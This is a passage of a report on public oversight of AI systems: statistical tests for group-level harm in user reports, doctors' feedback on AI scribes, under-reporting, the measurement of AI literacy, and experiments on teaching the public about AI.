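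(0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%

which is 5 or 6 reports out of 30. The probability of 9 or more is then about 0.08. That is weak evidence of extra harm, and all that has changed is an assumption about who fills in forms. Both calculations also assume that the reports are independent, which they wouldn't be if the charity had helped several members write theirs on the same afternoon.

Dai and colleagues use a factor called β to account for differences in how readily groups report harm. Their test raises an alarm about a group only when its share of reports exceeds β times its share of users. Analysts who believe that no group is more than 25% more likely than average to report a harm it suffers could set β at 1.75. An alarm would then imply that the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

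**Repeated checks** create another problem. Like testing many concerns in one audit, they make a false alarm more likely. Ten checks at the 5% level as reports come in raise the chance to roughly one in five. The simpler of the paper's two tests corrects for this by raising the number of reports needed. After *t* reports, the group must have sent more than

tβμ + C√(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂t)² ÷ α))

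where μ is the group's share of users, k is the number of groups tested, and α is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. C reflects how much the count varies by chance. The first term is the number of reports the analyst is willing to put down to the group's size and reporting habits. The second is the safety margin.

For the disabled users, with β = 1, one group and α = 5%, the threshold is about 9.2. Their 9 of the 30 reports therefore fall just short, even though the probability for a single check is 0.002. If the next report also came from a disabled user, 10 out of 31 would be enough. Testing ten groups instead of one would raise the number needed at 30 reports to 11. These figures use an approximate value of C that is strictly valid only for large numbers of reports, and the cautious version would require 14 even for one group.

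If the analyst assumes that disabled users report harm twice as readily as other users, she needs many more reports. If disabled users' share of reports stayed at 30%, the approximate test would raise an alarm after about 165 reports. But she can't check her assumption by collecting more reports. If disabled users actually reported four times as readily, they would file about 31% of reports even if both groups were harmed equally, so a 30% share would not be a sign of extra harm, even in a million reports.

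The agency needs data that don't depend on anyone's decision to report. It could check 400 randomly chosen conversations with disabled users and 400 with other users. The table shows two possible results.

| | Wrong answers to disabled users | Wrong answers to others | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) | The chatbot serves disabled users worse |
| Result B | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) | Disabled users mostly just report more |

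In result A, the gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. In result B, the interval runs from about −3 to 3, so a 5-point gap would be unlikely. Reviewers should also compare how serious the errors were, since one group can suffer worse consequences even when error rates are similar.

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on real vaccine reports from VAERS. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. Applied to the reports in the order they arrived, with β set at 2, the tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 myocarditis reports, in February or March 2021. But the researchers already knew which illness to look for, and they had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated because the official figures gave age and sex only separately.

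The second trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders and simulated who would complain. It searched 115 groups for those whose financially healthy applicants were refused loans unusually often. When healthier applicants were more likely to report, the more elaborate test, which adjusts the weight given to each new report, needed an average of 638 reports with β = 1.2 and more than 16,000 with β = 1.8. The approximate test was faster but less reliable. In one setting where people with worse finances reported more, the first group it flagged suffered only 1.05 times the average harm.

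The tests also tend to flag a larger group before a smaller one, even if the system harms both equally often relative to the average. When a single report describes something grave, investigators shouldn't wait for a test to flag a problem.

### What doctors reported about AI note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into one such product between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 doctors. Only 467 appointments (0.93%) had a text comment, and the comments came from 55 doctors. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, almost a third.

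The researchers used software to group similar comments, removed 77 that weren't about safety, and read through the groups. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5% of those remaining), was about medication errors. These errors included misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for reducing a dose. Another 37 comments reported that the scribe had attributed words or symptoms to the wrong person, or mixed up who was in the room. Some doctors reported diagnoses that the scribe had invented.

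The second-largest group, with 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It seems to reflect one sleep specialist who commented a lot, rather than the scribe being especially bad at sleep disorders. The group still appeared when the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments. Analysts should therefore always report how many people are behind a pattern, as well as how many reports.

The percentages are shares of comments, so 18.5% isn't the share of notes that contained a medication error. Dividing 72 by 50,123 wouldn't give that share either, because doctors may correct a note without telling anyone. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the patient-safety researcher Raj Ratwani says that his organisation's direct evaluations found multiple errors in each appointment's draft. He counts omissions and unwarranted additions, which needn't all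 be dangerous, and his organisation may have tested other products. Still, the difference between several errors per draft and one comment per hundred appointments suggests that a lack of comments is very weak evidence of safety.

A separate survey collected 428 responses from 279 doctors, only 50 of whom used the product in the main study. Some respondents also praised the scribe, saying that its notes were accurate and that it reduced the mistakes they made when typing and listening at once. Dai and colleagues treat their findings as signals that safety problems exist, and say that measuring the risk requires other data.

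All of these reporters were doctors. Patients may notice different errors, such as a wrong family history, but only if they see the notes. A hospital could ask them to check the summary they receive after a visit and report mistakes through the same scheme.

### Whose reports are missing

Someone who understands a system is more likely to notice its faults and find the reporting form, so the people who know least about AI may be largely missing from the data.

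Differences in reporting rates can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 well-informed claimants and 100 of 1,000 poorly informed ones. If 20% of those wrongly flagged in the first group report it and 4% in the second, the agency receives 10 reports from the well-informed claimants and 4 from the others. Unless analysts allowed for a large difference in reporting rates, the statistical test would wrongly point to the well-informed claimants as the group with more errors.

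There is good evidence that the reporting of problems to city services varies between neighbourhoods. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) analysed residents' reports of problems such as damaged street trees in New York and Chicago, and found that some neighbourhoods report comparable problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with more degree-holders, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents.

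The method relies on duplicate reports. The first report shows that a fallen tree exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people there report it. For example, if ten fallen trees wait a total of 50 days between first report and inspection, and attract 25 more reports in that time, the rate is one report every two days. At that rate, a similar tree would wait about two days for its first report. This separates slow reporting from a lack of fallen trees, which a simple count of reports can't do.

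The study compared neighbourhoods, so it doesn't prove that education makes an individual more likely to report. A degree is also not the same as knowing about AI. I expect such knowledge to matter more for reporting a problem with a fraud score than for reporting a fallen tree, which anyone can see. But expertise can also reduce reporting, as when doctors fix a note themselves instead of reporting the error.

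Duplicate reports are also little help with individual decisions, because usually only one claimant knows about a wrong flag. They could help with a chatbot that gives many people the same wrong answer.

An agency can look for errors that people didn't report by checking the system's answers at random. It can then ask the people who received wrong answers whether they noticed, whether they knew about the reporting form, and why they didn't use it. People who never noticed need a different remedy from people who noticed but were afraid to complain. Advice centres can also take reports by phone or in person from people who wouldn't use an online form.

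Teaching claimants about the system will probably increase the number of reports even if the system stays the same, so the agency should record when courses and publicity campaigns take place. Otherwise it may mistake a rise in reports caused by a course for a sign that the system is getting worse. Once an inquiry confirms a fault, the agency should search its records for everyone affected, since most of them may never have reported anything.

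## Measuring how much people understand about AI

An agency that teaches claimants about its fraud score needs a way to measure what they learned. Asking them how much they know is quickest, but their answers poorly predict how they would do on a test. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales that researchers had tried to validate, 13 of which relied on people rating themselves. The other three scored people's answers to test questions. Researchers have since published more tests of that kind, and a few have tried tasks that resemble real use.

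### Self-report scales

On a self-report scale, people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, for example, whether they could tell AI devices from other devices and whether they were skilled at using AI for everyday tasks.

On the AI Literacy Scale (AILS), people rate 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics from 1 to 7. The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) has 34 statements and takes about 16 minutes. It also covers topics such as controlling one's emotions when dealing with AI. A later paper, *Meta AI literacy scale*, developed a ten-statement version.

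Self-rating scales are cheap to run and don't require people to take a test. They are the right choice if the agency wants to know how confident people feel, which matters because a claimant who thinks she understands nothing about AI may never object to her fraud score. But the ratings may not reflect how much people understand. A claimant who has read a little about fraud scores may rate herself lower than one who has never thought about them, because she has some idea of what she doesn't know.

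### Tests with marked answers

A performance test has right and wrong answers. The AI literacy concept inventory (AI-CI) has 20 multiple-choice questions for middle-school pupils, mostly about general AI concepts and machine learning. Hornberger and colleagues' test, for university students, has 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task, and draws on Long and Magerko's competencies. One of its questions lists four research fields and asks which belongs to AI. The correct answer is natural language processing, which deals with human language, and one of the wrong options is blockchain.

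In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) built a test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), from questions in many earlier tests and online courses. They started with 282 questions, gave the best 107 to 514 German-speaking adults, and kept 51. The test takes about 22 minutes. They also propose an 18-question version, which would take about eight minutes at the same pace.

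*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of 20 questions, mostly about generative AI. One question asks students what to do after an AI tool has summarised a research paper, and the best option is to check the summary against the paper. Another asks which feature of a video proves that AI didn't make it, and the answer is that none of the listed features does.

SAIL4ALL, a test for adults, is harder to classify. It has 56 statements by Lintner's count and comes in two versions. In one, people mark each statement true or false. In the other, they use a five-point scale to show how confident they are. Lintner counts both as performance tests, which seems right, because the statements have correct answers and a person can't do well just by claiming to know a lot. But the second version measures boldness as well as knowledge. If two people correctly think a statement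 is true, the more certain one may score higher. The true/false version is better for measuring knowledge alone, although someone who guesses every answer would get about half right.

### Tasks that resemble real use

Realistic tasks take more work to write and mark, so some researchers use multiple-choice questions about a realistic situation instead. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) took its situations from the AI Incident Database. One described companies that use AI to screen job applications, and was based on an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. People had to identify the main problem and then choose a suitable remedy.

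A full task has people do the work themselves, such as checking a chatbot's answers against the official rules or collecting the pictures that an image-recognition system will learn from. This gives the most direct evidence of skill, but a result from one task may not carry over to another.

### Reliability and validity

A reliable test gives similar results when people's knowledge hasn't changed. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. It is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Alpha also gives an estimate of how far one person's score may be off:

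standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − alpha)

In Hornberger's test, the standard deviation was 5.6 marks and alpha was 0.82, so the standard error of measurement is about 2.4 marks. Someone who scores 19 out of 31 could plausibly have a true score from 14 to 24. The test is precise enough to compare the averages of two large groups of claimants, because individual errors mostly cancel out, but not to decide whether one caseworker should be allowed to review fraud scores.

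Parts of a test are less reliable than the whole. The short AICOS has an overall reliability of 0.84 on a related measure, but the reliability of its six sub-scores ranges from 0.39 to 0.56. An evaluator who uses it should report only the total score.

A high alpha doesn't prove that a test measures AI literacy. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* reports an alpha of 0.88 for AILS. The nurses rated themselves consistently, but they could have done so even if most of them misjudged their abilities.

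Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim. Test makers look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Content validity:** the questions cover the subject.
- **Convergent validity:** scores rise and fall with scores on similar tests.
- **Discriminant validity:** scores have little to do with measures of something else.
- **Criterion validity:** scores predict an outcome that matters.

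This evidence can be weaker than it sounds. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with 12 questions from two older tests, but about a quarter of AICOS also came from those tests. Markus and colleagues also count a correlation of just 0.04 with self-rated AI literacy as evidence for their test, because they distinguish knowledge from perceived knowledge. That is reasonable, but the low correlation also raises doubts about the self-report scale, which is supposed to measure AI literacy too. Their criterion was a five-question quiz that required technical knowledge, especially of IT. A claimant could fail that quiz and still be good at spotting a wrong decision.

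The evidence for the GLAT is somewhat better. Jin and colleagues asked 83 students with healthcare backgrounds to interpret charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then with a chatbot. Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for unaided performance and skill at reading charts. The effect was modest, with each additional standard deviation on the GLAT predicting an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skill didn't predict how well they did with the chatbot. The researchers designed the chatbot to make few mistakes, so the task mainly shows who could use its help well and gives little idea of who would notice its errors.

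Students can also lose marks on ethics questions for their political opinions. One GLAT question is whether society should restrict what generative AI produces, and the expected answer is evidently yes, to prevent harmful or misleading content. A student who thinks people should be free to see everything would lose a mark.

### How item response models work

Alpha describes a whole test. Item response models describe each question, and the simplest has one parameter, the question's difficulty:

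P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 73% chance on an easy question (b = −1) and a 27% chance on a hard one (b = 1).

If one group of average claimants answered ten of the easy questions and another answered ten of the hard ones, the first would average about 7.3 correct answers and the second about 2.7, though both know the same amount. An evaluator can use the model to correct for this difference in difficulty if the two tests share some questions. This is useful for testing people before and after a course, when they might remember the answers to an identical test.

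Zhang and colleagues used this model for their teachers' test. Jin and colleagues got a better fit by adding a second parameter, a, for how sharply a question separates people who know more from people who know less. Markus and colleagues added a third, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, a random guess is right about 25% of the time. If c = 0.25 to account for guessing and a = 1, the average person's chance of answering the hard question correctly rises from 27% to 45%. A class that scores 45% on a hard multiple-choice test may therefore know the answers to fewer than 45% of the questions.

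These models also show whose ability a test measures most precisely. The GLAT works best for students a little below average, and AICOS for people a little above the average of its German sample. These averages describe different groups, so an agency should try a test on a few dozen claimants before using it. If nearly all of them get most questions wrong, the test can't distinguish people who know a little from those who know nothing.

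A pilot should also check that people understand the wording. A long question may be harder for someone who reads it in her second language, even if she knows as much about AI as everyone else. Lintner found that nobody had tested any of the 16 scales for validity across cultures.

### Choosing an existing instrument

The table compares the leading instruments. The last column gives the gap most likely to matter to someone evaluating public oversight.

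| Instrument | Type | Questions | Intended for | Alpha | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAILS, short version | Self-report | 10 | Adults | 0.77 | Any check on what people claim |
| AILS | Self-report | 12 | General population | 0.88 among nurses | Any check on what people claim |
| AI-CI | Test | 20 | Middle-school pupils | Lintner rates the evidence as strong | Generative AI isn't one of its main topics |
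| Hornberger's test | Test | 31 | University students | 0.82 | Generative AI and how to evaluate a model |
| AICOS | Test | 51, or 18 in the short version | German-speaking adults | 0.83 for the long version | Practical tasks |
| GLAT | Test | 20 | University students | 0.80 | Most of what a person needs to question a fraud score |
| SAIL4ALL | Test | 56 | General population | Lintner rates the evidence as mixed | Objecting to a decision isn't one of its four themes |

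For German-speaking adults, AICOS is probably the best general test. For adults who read English, the true/false version of SAIL4ALL is a reasonable start because it takes only about nine minutes and was tested on people with an average age of about 46. The GLAT suits a course on chatbots, though some of its questions are going out of date. In one, the expected answer is that a language model can't summarise the latest market trends because its training data aren't current, but many chatbots can now search the web.

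### Do scores reflect training and predict performance?

Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, tested this on a six-week robotics course for the US Navy, which included six modules on using AI. Two groups of 13 trainees took the course, and eight in the first group came from community colleges. The first group took Hornberger's test almost unchanged. For the second, the researchers dropped 17 questions they considered outdated, obscure or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones on subjects such as matching AI tools to tasks. One of the old questions assumed that people understand irony better than AI does.

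Neither group's scores rose significantly, although trainees improved on the short quizzes that went with each module. The first group's result is hard to interpret because the number of trainees who took the final test is three in the paper's text and 12 in its table. Even 13 people are too few to detect anything but a large gain. After the course, the second group did worse on questions about data, perhaps because the course had them practise with data without stressing the terminology.

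The second group then competed against five early-career intelligence specialists. One task consisted of multiple-choice questions about naval situations. In one question, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it often contain only vague phrases. Competitors had to recognise that inconsistent labels would make it hard for the model to learn. The table shows how strongly scores on these questions and on the revised literacy test correlated with performance on three practical tasks, among the ten people with complete results.

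| Practical task | Revised literacy test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collecting and describing images for a robot | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Training a system to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario questions measured applied literacy better. They may be right, but ten people are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and the one for 0.43 from about −0.3 to 0.8. Scores on the two sets of questions also correlated at 0.74, so the two sets may measure much the same thing. Competitors answered the scenario questions only after the course, so nobody knows whether training raises those scores.

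An evaluator could reasonably use both kinds of question, and should also test some people who haven't taken the course. In the study by Zhao, Michal and colleagues, one group received no lesson, yet its average score on questions about datasets rose from 46% to 58%. The later questions may have been easier, or people may have learned from the first ones. Without that group, the researchers could have attributed a similar rise among people who took the lesson entirely to the lesson.

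### Claimed knowledge and measured knowledge

Zhang and colleagues gave 288 Taiwanese teachers a self-report scale and a test based on the same framework. Correlations between parts of the scale and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in test scores (0.24²). The researchers sorted the teachers into six profiles. One contained 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, and another contained 59 who rated themselves low but scored close to average.

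Unreliable measurement doesn't explain the weak correlation in the German result. It can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but correcting for it, by dividing 0.04 by the square root of the product of the two alphas (0.83 × 0.77), raises the correlation only to 0.05.

It is unclear whether education brings people's judgments of their own AI literacy closer to their actual literacy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teachers who had studied AI literacy judged themselves in a more balanced way. But when they analyzed teachers with and without that experience separately, only the teachers with it included a group that overestimated themselves.

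These results matter for any claim about how much the public understands. A survey that asks people how well they understand AI measures claimed knowledge, even if it has a perfect national sample. The studies that measured knowledge directly have mostly used volunteers:

- Hornberger's university students averaged 18.8 out of 31. Guessing would get about 7.5 of the 30 multiple-choice questions right.
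- The adults who took AICOS averaged about 29 out of 51. Those with a degree averaged 31, and those without one averaged 27.
- In a GLAT pilot with 200 students, 89% chose the right definition of generative AI, but only 27% knew that a language model produces text by predicting the next word. That is barely better than guessing among four options.

None of these figures represents a whole country. The AICOS sample came from an online panel, and a fifth of the participants worked or studied in IT or data science, so the German public would probably score lower. Li and colleagues also recruited their American respondents through an online panel.

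The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. The results will describe school pupils, not the adults affected by fraud scores. The OECD will also have to show that the questions are equally hard in different languages for pupils who know the same amount.

### What a measure for oversight should contain

A person who can define machine learning may still not recognize a wrong benefits decision or know whom to tell about it. The table suggests tasks for measuring the skills that most existing tests neglect, using the benefits agency as an example.

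| Skill | Task | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that AI is involved | Read a letter that calls a claimant to an interview | Points to the sentence about the score, or says that the letter doesn't make it clear |
| Judging whether an output is wrong | Check 20 chatbot answers against a page of official rules | Rejects the wrong answers and accepts the right ones |
| Knowing what one case can show | Decide from one person's score whether the software is biased against single parents | Says that this would take a comparison of many scores |
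| Explaining an error | Write two sentences objecting to a decision | Names the mistaken fact and the evidence against it |
| Finding the right channel | Use a phone or computer to find out where to object, and by when | Finds the office that can change the decision, and not just the feedback form |

The test must include some correct chatbot answers, so that the evaluator can distinguish people who can spot errors from people who are suspicious of every answer. If ten of 20 answers are wrong, someone who catches seven errors and wrongly rejects one correct answer has shown much more skill than someone who rejects all 20. The evaluator should therefore report both the errors caught and the correct answers rejected.

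Answers are easy to mark when an official rule settles them, but harder when people must say what went wrong inside a system. After eight experts reviewed their 24 scenarios, Li and colleagues moved two scenarios to a different category and accepted that four others had more than one plausible explanation. Test writers should also have experts review their questions, and should give credit for any answer that experts can defend. They should also consult people who have been through an appeal, who may know that the official route doesn't work as described.

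The test also needs enough cases. If a version with four cases has a reliability of 0.40, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts what would happen with *n* times as many similar cases:

new reliability = *n* × old reliability / (1 + (*n* − 1) × old reliability)

A test with 12 cases would have a reliability of about 0.67, and one with 20 cases would have about 0.77. The agency could keep the test short by giving each claimant only some of the cases and reporting results for the whole group. It should report each skill separately, because claimants who can't find the appeals office need different help from those who trust every score.

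## Teaching the public about AI

A benefits agency that wants claimants to understand its fraud score could post them a leaflet, build an online simulation or run an afternoon session at an advice centre. These formats differ greatly in cost, but experiments so far give only weak evidence that the more elaborate ones teach more. The agency should choose a format only after deciding whom to teach and what they should be able to do afterwards.

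### Planning a programme

Claimants and caseworkers need different courses. A caseworker needs practice in telling good flags from bad ones. A claimant needs to learn how to find out whether a score affected her case, how to check the facts behind the decision and where to object. Training advice workers may also be worthwhile, because twenty of them could help far more claimants than would ever attend a class, though not those who never ask for advice.

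The table suggests how to divide a two-hour session for claimants.

| Topic | What to cover | Exercise | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | It looks for features shared by people whom investigators caught | Guess which details of an invented case raise the score | 15 |
| How it fails | Outdated records, mixed-up identities, patterns that single out a group | Decide which of four invented cases contain a mistake | 30 |
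| How to question it | Telling a wrong fact from an unfair rule, and collecting evidence | Write a two-sentence objection | 45 |
| What rights people have | How to ask for reasons, where to appeal and by when | Find the right office and the deadline on a phone | 30 |

The least time goes to explaining how the system works, because a claimant can dispute a wrong address without knowing any machine learning. But the explanation must fit the system. A lesson on how chatbots produce text would help her doubt the agency's chatbot but teach her little about a score built from past investigations.

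The part on rights depends on local law and needs regular updating. For example, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026), EU rules have required organisations since August 2026 to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This requirement helps someone using the agency's chatbot, but not a claimant whose score appears on a caseworker's screen, because the claimant doesn't interact directly with the system that produced it.

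A longer course isn't necessarily better. The six-week Navy course described earlier didn't significantly raise literacy scores, although its groups were too small to reveal a modest gain. The agency should allow enough time for people to practise each task at least once with feedback.

### Reading compared with interactive simulation

The best comparison of formats comes from Zhao and colleagues, who analysed results from 605 adults in the United States. One group used interactive web pages where people could change a dataset or setting and see how the AI's results changed. Another read the same explanations as a PDF, and a third had no lesson. Each person was tested on one of four topics, with about 50 people for each combination of topic and format. Participants answered two questions about a realistic situation before the lesson and similar ones immediately after it.

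Some of the average scores were as follows.

| Skill | Interactive pages | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the problem with a dataset | 46% → 65% | 37% → 70% |
| Choosing a remedy for a lack of diversity | 65% → 86% | 62% → 74% |
| Choosing a remedy for unfairness | 61% → 78% | 61% → 65% |

The interactive pages did better in two rows and the PDF in one. Across all topics, after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores, the PDF group scored about one percentage point lower than the interactive group, and the group with no lesson scored about four points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the PDF could have been anywhere from about seven points worse than the interactive pages to five points better.

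Zhao and colleagues suggest that the interactive pages may be better than the PDF at helping people apply what they learned to other topics. On questions about untaught topics, people who had used the pages did significantly better than those who had no lesson, but not significantly better than those who had read the PDF. The researchers also treat equal performance on taught and untaught topics as a sign of transfer. This is weak evidence because a lesson that taught nothing could give the same result.

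After the lesson on language models, scores on that topic fell on some measures in all three groups, perhaps because language models are less intuitive than the other subjects. Yet people who had used the interactive pages about them rated their own AI literacy at 3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56, so a programme that relied on those ratings would have recorded the lesson as a success.

People who scrolled and clicked more didn't consistently learn more either. The agency therefore has little reason to pay for a simulation if a clear text covers the same ground. But the experiment doesn't show that a leaflet would work equally well in practice. The PDF readers were paid and had to enter a password from the end of the document before they could continue, while a real claimant can throw a leaflet away. An interactive page might be worth its cost if it persuaded more people to start and finish, which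 the agency could measure.

### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game called LLMimic, in which people play a language model as its developers train it. There are three stages:

1. In pretraining, players predict the next piece of text from a list of options with different probabilities.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learn to answer questions by imitating example answers.
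3. In the final stage, they compare two acceptable answers and pick the one that a "reward model", which stands in for human preferences, would score higher.

The game shows players an error score that rises when they choose badly, explains the point of each question and offers an AI tutor. It also includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation. At one point, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

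Fan and colleagues recruited 313 adults in the United States through Prolific in December 2025 and analysed the results of 274. They randomly assigned 141 of these to the game and 133 to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves from 1 to 7 on ten statements from a shortened version of MAILS. Total scores, which can range from 10 to 70, averaged 55.22 in the game group and 51.44 in the video group. The difference is about 0.4 points per statement, or a little over half a standard deviation.

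This is a rise in self-rated knowledge, since nobody took a graded test. The game group even rated themselves higher on choosing a tool to program an AI, although predicting words in a game gives little practice at that.

Each participant then met one of three AI agents that tried to influence them. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, as a fraudster might. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

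People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the video group, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent that imitated a fraudster. If the overall effect applied to that agent, about 22% of the people who had played the game would have agreed to pay.

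The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be very small. Persuasion was less common in the game group for all three agents, but only the combined result supports a general claim. Participants also knew the situations were simulated and they wouldn't lose real money. Their choices are closer to real behaviour than questionnaire answers are, but they don't show that players would resist a real fraudster.

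It is also unclear which part of the game worked. People with higher self-rated literacy were no harder to persuade, and the rise in literacy didn't explain the effect. The players had seen examples of manipulation, while the comparison group had watched a history video, so a simple warning about persuasive AI might have worked just as well. A stronger experiment would give the comparison group the same facts and examples as plain text.

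The game reduced donations to charity as well as payments to the fraudster, which suggests that it may make people more resistant to requests in general rather than better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones. Some results suggest otherwise. Players rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did, and among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity and less to the fraudster. But those amounts compare only people who agreed to pay, and the game may have changed who agreed.

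### Workshops, AI mistakes and audits

In a workshop, people can ask questions and bring their own letters, which they can't do with a PDF or a game. That matters for claimants because their problems differ so much, but a workshop needs a room, a trainer and people with a free afternoon. The next section covers research on whether such teaching, in a French workshop and an Estonian text, helps people catch errors.

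A teacher can also build lessons around an AI system's mistakes. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a university database course in which students criticised faulty AI-generated diagrams, worked out what had gone wrong and revised them. The 13 students' average score on seven multiple-choice questions about databases rose from 4.25 before the course to 6.83 during the midterm and final exams. This doesn't show that the AI mistakes helped, because the students answered the same questions each time, there was no comparison group, and students on a database course should learn about databases anyway.

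The course measured AI knowledge only at the start, so it can't show whether AI literacy improved. A trainer could still easily adapt the exercise by using the chatbot-checking task from the previous section and having claimants correct the wrong answers as well as spot them.

Auditing goes further, because participants have to find the mistakes themselves and work out how common they are. A class of teenagers could ask an image generator for 50 pictures of a doctor, count how many show women, and discuss what the right share would be. They would see why a single picture can't reveal a bias. The exercise could also give the developer useful evidence.

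An audit can produce useful findings without teaching its participants much. The PHAWM workshops, for example, were design sessions and don't show how much the participants learned. To test whether auditing teaches people about AI, half a class could audit a system while the other half reads a report of an earlier audit. Both halves would then judge outputs from a new system. If the auditors did no better than the readers, the main reason to run the audit would be its findings.

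### Checking whether the effects last

None of the three studies followed people after the lesson or course ended.

| Study | Learning | Behaviour | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Higher marks on most topics, but no significant difference between formats | Not measured | Straight after the lesson |
| Fan and colleagues | Higher self-ratings, with no marked test | Fewer people persuaded in simulated choices | Straight after the lesson |
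| Hosseini | Higher marks in databases | No comparison with other students | End of the course |

Lasting effects matter because a claimant may need what she learned months later, when a letter arrives. An agency can measure these effects by offering the course to a random half of the people who sign up and keeping the rest on a waiting list until after the last test. The average scores in this example are invented.

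| | Before | Straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Waiting list | 50% | 58% | 57% |

People who took the course initially gained 20 points, while those on the waiting list gained 8, so the course's immediate effect was about 12 points. Three months later, the gains were 10 and 7 points, so the effect had shrunk to 3.

The agency must test more people to detect a smaller effect. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, it would need roughly 45 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point effect, but about 700 in each to detect a 3-point effect. An agency that can't recruit that many could at least send claimants a reminder with the appeal deadline and the office's address, so they don't have to rely on memory.

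The agency should also record what people do. It could compare how many people in each group asked for the reasons behind a decision, and how many of their objections a reviewer upheld. The number of objections alone wouldn't show whether people had become better at finding errors.

### The OECD and Commission framework for schools

On 18 June 2026 the OECD and the European Commission presented an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It sets out what pupils should learn and includes classroom examples, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. The framework's website, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Commission, 2026), reports that a May 2025 draft drew comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries. The consultation was wide, but it doesn't show whether the framework works in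 a classroom.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists the framework's four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework* counts 22 competences across these domains and says the framework covers fairness, transparency, accountability and misinformation throughout rather than as a separate topic.

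The names of the domains mostly describe people as users. "Shaping AI" sounds closest to oversight, but pupils could do that by designing their own system without ever challenging someone else's. Spreading ethics through every lesson should help pupils connect it to real uses, but it also makes ethics easier to skip when time is short. A teacher can check the balance of a lesson by separately counting the minutes pupils spend producing something with AI, deciding whether to accept an output, and learning what to do about a harmful decision.

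AI lessons could reasonably spend less time on basic use. Rostan, in *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, cites surveys in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools at least several times a week. Frequent use doesn't make them skilled, but few of these pupils need an introduction to chatbots. They are less likely to know that a school or employer might use software to judge them.

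### National support in Germany and Spain

The public support available in Germany and Spain is closely tied to work. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points organisations to free online courses and a national network of about 100 AI trainers. The trainers run workshops and demonstrations for small and medium-sized businesses and help them find and introduce uses of AI.

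The regulator suggests teaching in three stages. Everyone first learns the basics of data and AI, including general risks. Staff then study the systems their organisation uses and the law that applies to them, and finally train for their own role. The guidance says that people should be able to question AI critically, and the stages cover legal and ethical issues. But the suggested content doesn't include how someone outside the organisation can object to a decision, so a firm could follow it well and still have no one who knows what to tell a rejected applicant.

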